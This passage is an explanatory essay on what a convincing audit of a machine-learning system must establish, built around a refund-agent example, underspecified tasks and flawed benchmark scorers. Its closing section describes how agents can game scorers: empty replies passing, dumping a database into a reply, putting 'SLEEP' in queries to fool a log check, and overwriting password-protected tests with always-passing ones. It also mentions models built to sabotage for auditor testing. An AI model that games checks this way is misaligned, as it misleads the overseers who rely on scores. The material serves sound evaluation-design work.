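# What a convincing audit of a machine-learning system must establish, and how to test each requirement

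## What an audit is and what its evidence has to do

An audit of a machine-learning system is a structured examination that produces evidence for or against a stated claim about the system, for readers who took no part in the examination. The name and much of the method come from older fields such as finance and information security. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit in any field as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against existing standards. In one of the best-known AI audits, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that the US justice system used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and in 2016 reported that it was biased against defendants of colour.

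Verma and colleagues note that outsiders give little credence to developers' audits of their own systems, partly because companies rarely publish the results. External auditors have more credibility but usually less access to the system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) distinguish *black-box* access, where the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, from *white-box* access to the model's internal workings and *outside-the-box* access to things like training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They conclude that readers cannot properly interpret an audit unless they know what access the auditor had and what methods the auditor used.

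An audit involves both testing a system and judging what the results show. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for robustness, meaning whether a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions change. A test produces observations. The auditor must then decide whether those observations, along with any logs, documentation and monitoring records, are adequate evidence for the claim, and must state the limits of that decision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, makes a related distinction between *evaluation*, which measures or characterises a property, and *verification*, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. For example, a model's accuracy on a set of questions is an evaluation result,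 and someone must still determine whether it supports what the developer told customers.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refund requests. The agent approves each request, refuses it, or refers it to a human employee. The developer claims that at least 95% of the agent's decisions are correct. The shop's managers want to know whether to believe this, so they hire an auditor, who draws 500 past requests and collects the agent's decision on each.

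The *audited system* is the whole agent, meaning the language model, its tools, its instructions and the software around it. If the developer later swaps the model or rewrites the instructions, the evidence will be about the earlier system. The *auditor* is whoever gathers the evidence, which may be a person, a team or another AI agent. The *scorer* is whatever marks the system's outputs right or wrong. For refund decisions, it might be an answer key written by experienced staff, or a second language model that grades each decision against the shop's policy. A *finding* is a specific statement by the auditor that the system has or lacks some fault.

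The *claim* is the statement that the audit is meant to support or refute, and it needs a scope and a threshold. Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as one that identifies the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criteria for acceptance. The developer's sentence is incomplete by this definition. It gives a threshold of 95% but doesn't specify which requests it covers (all of them, or only routine ones in English), which version of the refund policy applies, or what makes a decision correct.

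### From an output to a conclusion

Suppose a customer wants a refund on headphones that arrived 40 days ago, and the policy allows 30. The agent refuses, and that refusal is an output. The scorer gives it a score of "correct" because it matches the answer key. Over all 500 requests, the scorer marks 480 decisions correct, or 96%. The auditor reads the 20 failures, notices that most of them involve gifts, and after further checks reports the finding that the agent mishandles requests from people who did not pay for the item. Finally, the auditor draws a conclusion about whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, refutes it, or does neither.

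An error at any of these steps carries through to the end. Suppose ten of the 480 passes were *false passes*, wrong decisions that the scorer marked correct, and the scorer marked no correct decisions wrong. Then the agent got 470 requests right, which is 94%, and the sample falls short of the threshold. This error can't be detected from the tally alone, so someone has to check the scorer.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, analyse the early part of the chain. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a method of scoring, and an agentic benchmark sets tasks that take many steps and the use of tools. They call an evaluation rigorous if and only if two equivalences hold:

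$$\text{target capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive score}$$

The left-hand equivalence, *task validity*, means that a system can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure. The right-hand one, *outcome validity*, means that the scorer gives a positive mark if and only if the system has succeeded.

Their example of a failure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service and is close to the refund case. Its airline tasks include requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to these as a success. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A refund agent that refused everybody could do equally well on a sample full of bad requests.

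Benchmark research mostly stops at reporting scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. An auditor also has to reach findings and a conclusion, and the auditing literature offers more guidance on both.

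*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of audit evidence. The developer discloses some of it, in documents such as model cards (short public descriptions of a model), and the auditor depends on the accuracy of those disclosures. The auditor obtains the rest by experimenting on the system. In the refund case, the developer's accuracy report is disclosed evidence, and the auditor's run of 500 requests can confirm or contradict it.

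### Marking the answers and marking the findings

The scorer checks the agent's answers, but in an ordinary audit nobody has an answer key for checking the auditor's findings, which can also be wrong. If the auditor reports that the agent mishandles gifts and says nothing about electronics, the shop cannot tell whether the agent handles electronics correctly or the auditor missed a fault. Researchers address this by planting a fault themselves, so that they know at least one correct finding and can check whether the auditor reaches it.

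The idea goes back to Chris Olah, who researches interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In Olah's "auditing game", one researcher tampers with a network, for example by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to work out what the first one did, using interpretability tools and without looking at the pictures the network gets wrong.

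Hubinger expanded this into a research proposal for language models, dated 11 August 2021 in LessWrong's *AI Auditing* index. His version has three players: a judge, an attacker and an auditor. The judge writes a specification of how the model should behave and gives it to the other two. The attacker then produces a model that violates the specification, by further training or by editing the weights directly, and tries for the worst violation that the auditor will still miss. The auditor must describe in words how the model departs from the specification, and may run the model and inspect its internals but cannot see its training data or the original model. The judge, who knows exactly what the attacker did, grades the description.

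An auditor can earn partial credit. In one of Hubinger's examples, the attacker trains a model on media from one side of the political spectrum, and the auditor gets a medium-low score for reporting only that the model talks about politics too much. In the shop example, suppose the attacker has made the agent approve every request that mentions a lawyer. An auditor who reports that "the agent is too generous" has identified a small part of the fault, while one who reports that "the agent gives in to legal threats" has identified nearly all of it.

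One reader of the proposal pointed out that any large model falls short of a broad specification in many ways unrelated to the attacker, so an auditor may report a real fault that matches nothing on the judge's key. Hubinger suggested that the attacker plant a bigger fault than those already there, or that the judge tighten the specification, for example by supplying a baseline model for comparison. The key can still be wrong with either remedy. In another of his examples, the attacker tries to remove all knowledge of transformers, a type of language model, and the auditor discovers that the model still understands them and lacks only the word. The auditor's description contradicts the attacker's intention but deserves a high mark, because the attacker was mistaken about the result. Someone who marks findings therefore has to check the key, just as someone who marks refund decisions does.

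The rules about wrong answers and guesses also apply to audits. An auditor who reports a fault that the system does not have should get no credit, however plausible the report. An auditor also shouldn't get credit for listing forty suspicions in the hope that one is the planted fault. Zhu and colleagues warn benchmark designers about systems that similarly list every possible answer. One safeguard is to include sound systems in the exercise. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in a 2026 test with three models built to sabotage and two benign ones, so an auditor who reported sabotage every time would have been wrong twice. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, also want audit reports to give the false alarm rate next to the detection rate wherever someone has measured the auditor's performance.

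### Six requirements

Evidence must meet six requirements to convince an outsider. Each appears below with an audit of the refund agent that fails to meet it.

1. The evidence must allow for tasks that nobody fully specified. An audit fails if its answer key accepts only "refuse" for a damaged parcel, when a reasonable reading of the policy also permits the agent to refer the case.
2. The scorer must give no credit for incorrect solutions. An audit fails if the scorer checks that the agent sent a polite reply and closed the request, and never checks whether the decision was right.
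3. Low-confidence guesses must earn no credit. An audit fails if 96% of the sampled requests deserve approval, so that an agent can beat the threshold by approving everything unread.
4. The result must hold up when someone changes the test. An audit fails if the agent scores 96% on the original messages and far less once the auditor rewords them without altering the facts.
5. Someone other than the auditor must be able to check the evidence. An audit fails if the report gives the figure of 96% and withholds the requests, the decisions and the scoring rules.
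6. The evidence must justify the conclusion. An audit fails if all 500 requests come from a quiet week in February and the report vouches for the agent at Christmas.

The list draws on several literatures, and common criteria are still being developed. Brundage and colleagues write that no universally accepted set of auditing criteria exists for the most capable systems. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are only beginning to emerge. Some of the listed requirements have official backing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluations of a model must be reproducible and must have both internal and external validity (external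 validity means that results carry over to real conditions).

Concern about underspecified tasks comes from both machine-learning research and algorithmic auditing. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021) applied the term to training. It reports that fifty versions of one image classifier were produced with small changes between them, and that the standard training procedure did not determine how badly pixelation or motion blur would hurt the result. In an audit, the underspecified part is the description of the task. Benbouzid and colleagues count more than twenty ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which contradict one another. An auditor who checks a system only against its developer's chosen measure will miss whatever the developer failed to think of. Benbouzid and colleagues cite COMPAS as a system for which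 meeting the specification was not enough.

The rules against rewarding wrong answers and guesses come from benchmark design. Zhu and colleagues put both on a checklist, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. In alignment auditing, the search for hidden or unintended aims in AI models, games like Hubinger's apply the same rules to the auditor's findings.

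The requirement that results hold when the test changes comes from robustness research and from safety assurance, the engineering discipline of showing that a system is safe enough to operate. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness to another. For example, a classifier that copes with noisy images may still fail in fog. They compiled 44 requirements for robustness audits alone, drawing on 74 publications and a survey of 128 practitioners. Practitioners mostly agreed with the list, though nobody has yet measured how well it works in a real audit. In safety assurance, the University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario and for test data not used in training.

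*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report by Miles Brundage and others, argued that ethical principles are not binding and that developers should make claims precise enough for outsiders to verify. Brundage and colleagues now ask auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning fully enough for another auditor to repeat the work. Ghanem and Al-Bander go further and grade evidence by who could have altered it without being detected.

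They also explain that a badly designed audit can earn a high grade for evidence that is well attested but irrelevant. A tamper-proof log of the 500 decisions would prove that the agent made them, but not that the requests resemble those it will meet next year. Safety assurance and algorithmic auditing both call for an explicit argument to bridge that gap. Benbouzid and colleagues favour having developers write a structured argument for why their system is good enough, with its assumptions stated, so that the auditor can challenge each part. The refund agent's developer would have to state in writing that February's customers behave like December's, and the auditor could then check that claim against the December requests.

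## Deciding what counts as correct when the task is underspecified

Researchers use the word *underspecified* for two problems. A task is underspecified when its description leaves open which of several outputs is correct. For example, if the shop's refund policy doesn't cover damaged parcels, approving the refund and referring the case to an employee are both defensible. Training is underspecified when one procedure can produce several models that score alike on the standard test but behave differently in use. The developer might train the refund agent twice, get 96% both times, and then discover that only one of the two agents handles requests in Spanish well.

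An underspecified task leaves the auditor unsure how to mark an answer. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) identifies two causes. An *ambiguous* task gives too little information to settle on one interpretation. "Within 30 days" is ambiguous if the policy doesn't say whether to count from the order or the delivery. A *vague* task doesn't say where to draw a line, as when a policy covers "damaged" goods but doesn't say whether a small scratch counts. In the paper's simulated experiment, using an answer key with only one correct answer per item underestimated the model's true performance.

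### Answer keys that reject correct work

The errors behind that underestimate are *false fails*, correct outputs that the scorer marks incorrect. Software engineering has some of the best-documented cases. SWE-bench is a benchmark built from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a report and edits the project's code, and it succeeds if the code passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check their own repair, which is only one of the possible repairs.

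OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks by 93 software developers, three to a task. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified problem statements and 61.1% for tests that might fail valid solutions. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they are missing something. To pass, an agent must add a deprecation warning in the exact words that the library's developers later agreed on, in a discussion the agent can't see.

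OpenAI removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks and built a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, from 500 of the remainder. That percentage probably overstates how many tasks were flawed, because one serious objection from any of the three reviewers was enough to remove a task. Still, the flaws had clearly lowered scores. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one. Part of that increase could have come from a shift towards easier tasks, so OpenAI also compared tasks of similar difficulty, and scores rose there too.

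This review still missed many flawed tasks. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required one particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a valid repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in the sympy mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

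OpenAI had picked tasks that its model failed, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, which is still 16% of the 500. Reviewing only failures also biases an audit, because the reviewer can change fails to passes but not passes to fails, so the score can only go up. An auditor needs to review a sample of the passes just as carefully, since scorers also accept wrong answers.

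False fails can also distort comparisons between systems, because a key that is too narrow favours systems that have already seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests fail any solution that lacks a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's history. An equally able model without that memory would have failed.

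OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or memory.

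In this audit, OpenAI gave AI agents access to each project's code so they could separate ordinary ambiguity from underspecification. An engineer can often resolve an ambiguous request by reading the surrounding code and following its conventions, and it is fair to expect the same of an AI agent. A task is truly underspecified only if nobody could reasonably infer the missing requirement. The same test applies to refunds: if the policy doesn't mention gifts but the shop's help page does, and the agent can read that page, it is fair to count a mishandled gift refund as the agent's mistake.

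### Fixing the acceptable set in advance

To avoid false fails, an auditor can give each case an *acceptable set* of every output that a reasonable reading of the task permits. For the damaged parcel, the set contains "approve" and "refer". Someone might enlarge the set after seeing what the agent did, so the auditor should fix it beforehand.

1. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down the plausible readings of the task.
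2. Several reviewers work through the cases separately, without seeing the agent's decisions, and mark every decision that a reasonable reading permits.
3. The auditor compares the agent's decisions with these sets. A decision outside the set is a violation and a decision inside it is permitted. If the reviewers can't establish what the set is, the case is undecidable.
4. The auditor reports the result under each reading, along with the number of undecidable cases.

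Qian and Ge (2026), in *From Output Quality to Auditability*, argue that auditors should declare an *audit specification* before starting. It fixes the property under examination, the evidence that counts, the context, the means of checking and the remaining risk the auditor will accept. They also argue that benchmarks should include the specification and show how much the result changes under plausible alternatives. A scientist might care most about reproducibility, for example, and a regulator about where the data came from. If both declare their specifications, a reader can see why their verdicts differ. Qian and Ge propose this as a research agenda and have not tested it on real audits.

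There is better evidence about step 2. Reviewers usually have to choose a single answer, a format known as *forced choice*. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compare it with asking for a *response set*, meaning every answer that the reviewer considers reasonable. Suppose reviewers have to say whether the agent was right to refuse a certain refund, and 60% say yes and 40% say no. One possibility is that the reviewers are truly split, with every one of them sure of the answer. Another is that 30% think only "yes" is right, 10% think only "no" is right, and the remaining 60% find both answers defensible and toss a coin. If $\theta$ stands for the share of reviewers with each view, and $f$ for the fraction of the coin-tossers who end up at "yes", then

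$$P(\text{yes}) = \theta_{\text{yes only}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}} = 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

Both groups produce the same forced-choice figures, but 90% of the second group would accept the refusal as reasonable, compared with 60% of the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, you cannot work out response sets from forced choices. The exception is a fully specified task, such as one that offers a "maybe" option and tells reviewers exactly when to use it.

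This matters when an auditor chooses a scorer. Many auditors now use a *judge model*, a language model that marks other systems' outputs, and pick the one that agrees best with human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues tested commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as factual consistency, relevance and toxicity. They collected both forced choices and response sets from each model. The human raters had given only forced choices, so the researchers simulated a range of response sets that the same people might have given.

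On the toxicity task, the format changed which model ranked first. When the researchers measured agreement with forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first of eight and Mistral Small came seventh. Against response sets, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which content to filter out were 30% less consistent with the human ones. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports a shortfall of up to 31% from choosing a judge by forced choice. The size of these gaps depends on the simulated human responses, so other auditors should not expect the same numbers, but the proof about lost information doesn't depend on the simulation.

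Collecting response sets need not cost much. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets for just 100 items, and using them to correct the rest, worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. An auditor who has only old forced-choice data can still compare the full distribution of human ratings with the judge's, rather than just the most common answers. This worked about as well as using response sets as long as reviewers who chose one answer seldom found the other acceptable too.

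### The refund agent under four marking rules

Suppose the auditor draws a fresh sample of 500 refund requests and follows the four steps. The reviewers find that 440 requests have one acceptable decision, 45 have two, and 15 are undecidable. The agent is right on 418 of the 440 and makes an acceptable decision on 43 of the 45. The shop also has an older answer key that lists one decision per request, and the agent matches it on only 24 of the same 45. The developer claims that at least 95% of the agent's decisions are correct.

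| Marking rule | Correct decisions | Score | Does it reach 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-answer key, leaving out undecidable requests | 442 of 485 | 91.1% | No |
| Acceptable sets, leaving out undecidable requests | 461 of 485 | 95.1% | Yes |
| Acceptable sets, counting undecidable requests as wrong | 461 of 500 | 92.2% | No |
| Acceptable sets, counting undecidable requests as right | 476 of 500 | 95.2% | Yes |

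The agent's behaviour is the same in every row. The one-answer key produces 19 false fails. These explain the whole difference between the first two rows, so the auditor can set that key aside. Choosing among the other three is harder.

Leaving out the undecidable requests gives the developer a reason to argue that hard cases are undecidable. The agent has committed 24 violations (22 on the requests with one acceptable decision and two on the others). If the developer persuaded the reviewers to reclassify ten of them as undecidable, the score would rise from 95.1% to 461 out of 475, or 97.1%, without any improvement in the agent. If the auditor reports the last two rows as a range instead, the lower end stays at 92.2% however many violations are reclassified. Guerdan and colleagues (2024), with a similar aim, offer a way to estimate a range for a model's performance when the evaluator only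 partly knows which items are indeterminate.

The range of 92.2% to 95.2% includes the threshold, so this sample does not settle the claim. Reaching 95% takes 475 correct decisions, so the agent would have to be right on at least 14 of the 15 undecidable requests. The shop's managers could check this by ruling on those 15 requests, ideally before they learn what the agent decided.

### When the rules conflict

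Sometimes a case is undecidable because the rules contradict each other, which leaves the acceptable set empty. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a large-scale search for contradictions and other unclear guidance in *model specifications*, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The team included researchers from Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab.

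They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user who is about to face a company's board wants a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues generated more than 410,000 of these scenarios and collected answers from twelve leading models. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and placed every answer on it. The disagreement among a group of models $M$ on a request $x$ is the standard deviation of their scores $r_i^v$, taken for whichever of the two values divides the models more:

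$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

Models trained on a clear rule should act alike, so disagreement among them suggests that the rule is unclear. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea by having three judge models check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. According to a majority of the judges, all five models failed at once in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Within the strong-disagreement group, the rate ranged from 0.7% where disagreement was lowest to 9.7% where it was highest.

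When five models give very different answers and every answer breaks the rules, the rules may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues read individual cases and found contradictions in OpenAI's specification, which told models to assume the best about users and also to avoid giving out risky information. For some requests with both a legitimate and a harmful use, helping broke the second rule and refusing broke the first. An auditor should report such a case as a fault in the specification and not count it against the model.

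Disagreement between models is an imperfect guide, however. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the specification, which told models to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Because the models agreed, the disagreement score would not have flagged the case. Models from one company can also share a fault unrelated to the wording of the rules.

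The three judges also applied the specification differently. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than mistakes.

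As in the refund example, the choice of rule changes the result. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time if a majority of judges had to object, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough. An audit with a single judge model would have missed this difference.

### Too little tolerance and too much

When a specification is unclear, an auditor can nearly always find behavior that violates it. A reader raised this objection to Hubinger's auditing game. If the specification requires only that the model complete text as an average person would, the auditor might report that the model gets wrong whether a paperclip is bigger than a staple.

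Hubinger suggested a bigger planted fault and a tighter specification, and also argued that the auditor can do better because the question has a right answer. If the attacker trained the model on a particular set of texts, the auditor can keep improving their methods until they can identify those texts.

Nobody has planted anything in an ordinary audit, so only the tighter specification carries over. The shop could ask experienced employees to decide the same 500 requests and use their decisions as a baseline. If the employees handle scratched goods as inconsistently as the agent does, the auditor has found a gap in the policy rather than a defect peculiar to the agent. The claim's threshold also helps, because a developer who claims 95% allows up to 25 wrong decisions in 500, so one bad refusal doesn't refute the claim.

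Too much tolerance can also excuse real faults. Suppose that 30 of the 45 requests with two acceptable decisions depend on whether the 30 days run from the order or from the delivery. The agent counts from the order date in 17 of them and from the delivery date in 13. Each decision is acceptable on its own, but customers with identical requests are getting different answers. The agent has 448 correct decisions out of 485 (92.4%) if the shop's rule is the order date, and 444 (91.5%) if it is the delivery date. It reaches 95.1% only if the auditor lets it switch between readings from one customer to the next.

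The auditor should therefore apply each reading to the whole sample, and accept different decisions from case to case only where the policy leaves the choice to the employee. Even then, the pattern of decisions may matter more than any single one. For example, employees may be allowed to either approve or refer a request about a damaged parcel. If the agent approves most such requests in fluent English but refers most of those in broken English, each decision is permitted, but the agent still has a fault. To find it, the auditor would have to include equal treatment in the specification and test for it across the sample.

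The set of acceptable answers can also be so wide that good and mediocre answers both pass. In one of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked how to build tools for self-defence. All the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed them all. That may be enough to support a claim that the models are safe, but not a claim that they are helpful.

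### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even with a perfect answer key, two models can agree on every test case and differ on other inputs. Google Research describes underspecified training as a gap between the requirements that practitioners have in mind and those that the training process enforces. The standard account is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), who built on earlier studies of equally accurate models. In the journal version (2022), they call a training pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

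They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the rate $\beta$ at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days $D$ for which they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ follows

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$, and also when $\beta = 0.4$ and $D = 5$, so both pairs of values fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 15% with the second. If a training procedure uses only the early data, which forecast it produces depends on arbitrary details such as its starting values.

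D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same thing in full-scale systems. They trained several copies of a model, changing only something that shouldn't matter, usually the *random seed*, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. After confirming that the copies did about equally well on the standard test, they ran *stress tests*, which probe behaviour the standard test doesn't cover.

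The fifty image classifiers described earlier averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two of the classifiers disagreed on about a quarter of standard photographs of everyday objects, and on about half of photographs showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings.

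The language experiments used BERT, a 2018 model that developers adapted to many tasks. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch and adapted each one twenty times, which gave 100 models for each task. On one task, working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then measured how closely each model's predictions followed the real share of women in each profession, even when the sentence made the answer clear. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across models, and from 0.3 to 0.7 on a task about the similarity of sentences, and how strongly a model relied on gender was almost unrelated to its accuracy.

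The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For ten copies of a skin-condition model, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but the difference was unlikely to be due to chance for only one skin type, and the researchers call that result exploratory. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from mostly British data. A predictor's performance on British patients was only weakly related to its performance on others, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

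Models often do worse when conditions change. Copies of a model trained in the same way had different weaknesses, so the training data and method had not determined the behaviour. A mismatch between the training data and the real world is a common explanation, but it can't be the only one here, because it would have given every copy the same weaknesses. Better training data might not have helped unless it was relevant to the behaviour being tested.

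D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress-test result describes one trained model, not the method that produced it. If the refund agent's developer retrains it with a new seed and it again scores 96%, the old audit still doesn't cover the new agent. The models in these experiments are old and small by current standards, and repeating them on a leading model would mean training it many times. But the larger of the two image classifiers showed the same pattern, so there's little reason to assume scale removes the problem.

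### Requirements missing from a prompt

Many developers now rent a language model instead of training one, and write a prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a prompt leaves out something the developer or users care about. For example, a prompt for a travel adviser might set the tone and forbid bookings but not ask the model to mention visas.

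Yang and colleagues drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked the outputs against all 20. When a judge model did the checking, it agreed with human reviewers 95.6% of the time on average. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, in effect by guessing what the developer wanted. That figure fell to 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

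Models that guessed unstated requirements correctly sometimes stopped doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3. When a requirement was missing from the prompt, performance on it fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. The August version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May 2024 version to write text that readers could skim. A developer who had tested only the May version would have had no reason to put that requirement in the prompt.

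Putting every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve this. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, the models became worse at following each one, by as much as 19%. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long prompts better. Prompts worked better when they spelled out only the requirements that a model would otherwise miss. The researchers recommend regularly testing every important requirement, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

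An auditor needs a list of requirements separate from the prompt, and the readings and acceptable sets from the four-step procedure can serve as one. Suppose the refund agent's prompt doesn't include an instruction to tell customers why they were refused, but the current model does so anyway. A later version could stop giving reasons while making the same refund decisions, and an audit based only on the prompt would give it the same score. If the auditor has listed giving reasons as a requirement, the developer can test for it after every change of model.

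## Checking that the scorer does not credit incorrect solutions

A scorer that accepts every reasonable answer can still accept incorrect ones. False passes are easier to overlook than false fails, because a developer whose system loses marks unfairly will probably complain, but nobody has much reason to query a pass.

Published benchmarks often have this problem. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks and on faults that other researchers had documented. They applied it to ten of the benchmarks. In seven, the scores did not reliably show whether the system had succeeded or failed. Eight of the ten came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design.

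### How wrong outputs pass

The simplest cause is a test that covers too little. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) counted the tests in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software repairs described earlier. In the median task, a single test checks whether the agent has fixed the bug, and about 50 others check that it hasn't broken anything else. A repair that handles the one tested input but fails on similar ones will pass.

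More tests don't help if they are all alike. In KernelBench, agents write fast programs for graphics chips, and the scorer compares each program's output with that of a correct program on random inputs. The scorer varies the numbers but never the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this inflates the share of programs marked correct by 31 percentage points. They also warn against inputs that can't reveal a fault. For example, the function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so if every test input is negative, a program that always outputs zero passes every test.

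Sometimes the answer key is wrong, or the scorer checks for the wrong sign of success. CVE-Bench measures whether agents can break into websites. In one kind of attack, the agent inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and learns something from the delay. The scorer searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

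An agent can also pass by doing nothing, as in τ-bench's airline tasks. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions with no answer, and its judge model accepted an empty reply to those. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the scorer only checks whether the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent can pass by copying the entire database into its reply.

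A judge model can credit a solution that only looks correct. If the refund agent refuses a customer and cites "section 4.2" of the shop's policy, the judge may accept the refusal even though the policy has no such section. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on "hallucinated correctness", in which a judge infers from a plausible output that an agent did the work, without checking the record of what it did. In the paper's own pilot runs, the judge gave points to empty outputs and to agents that had never produced the required files.

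Finally, a system can interfere with the scorer or find the answers. SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, keeps its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent can reach. The password stops the agent from reading the tests but not from overwriting them. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without completing any tasks.

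### Testing the scorer before trusting it

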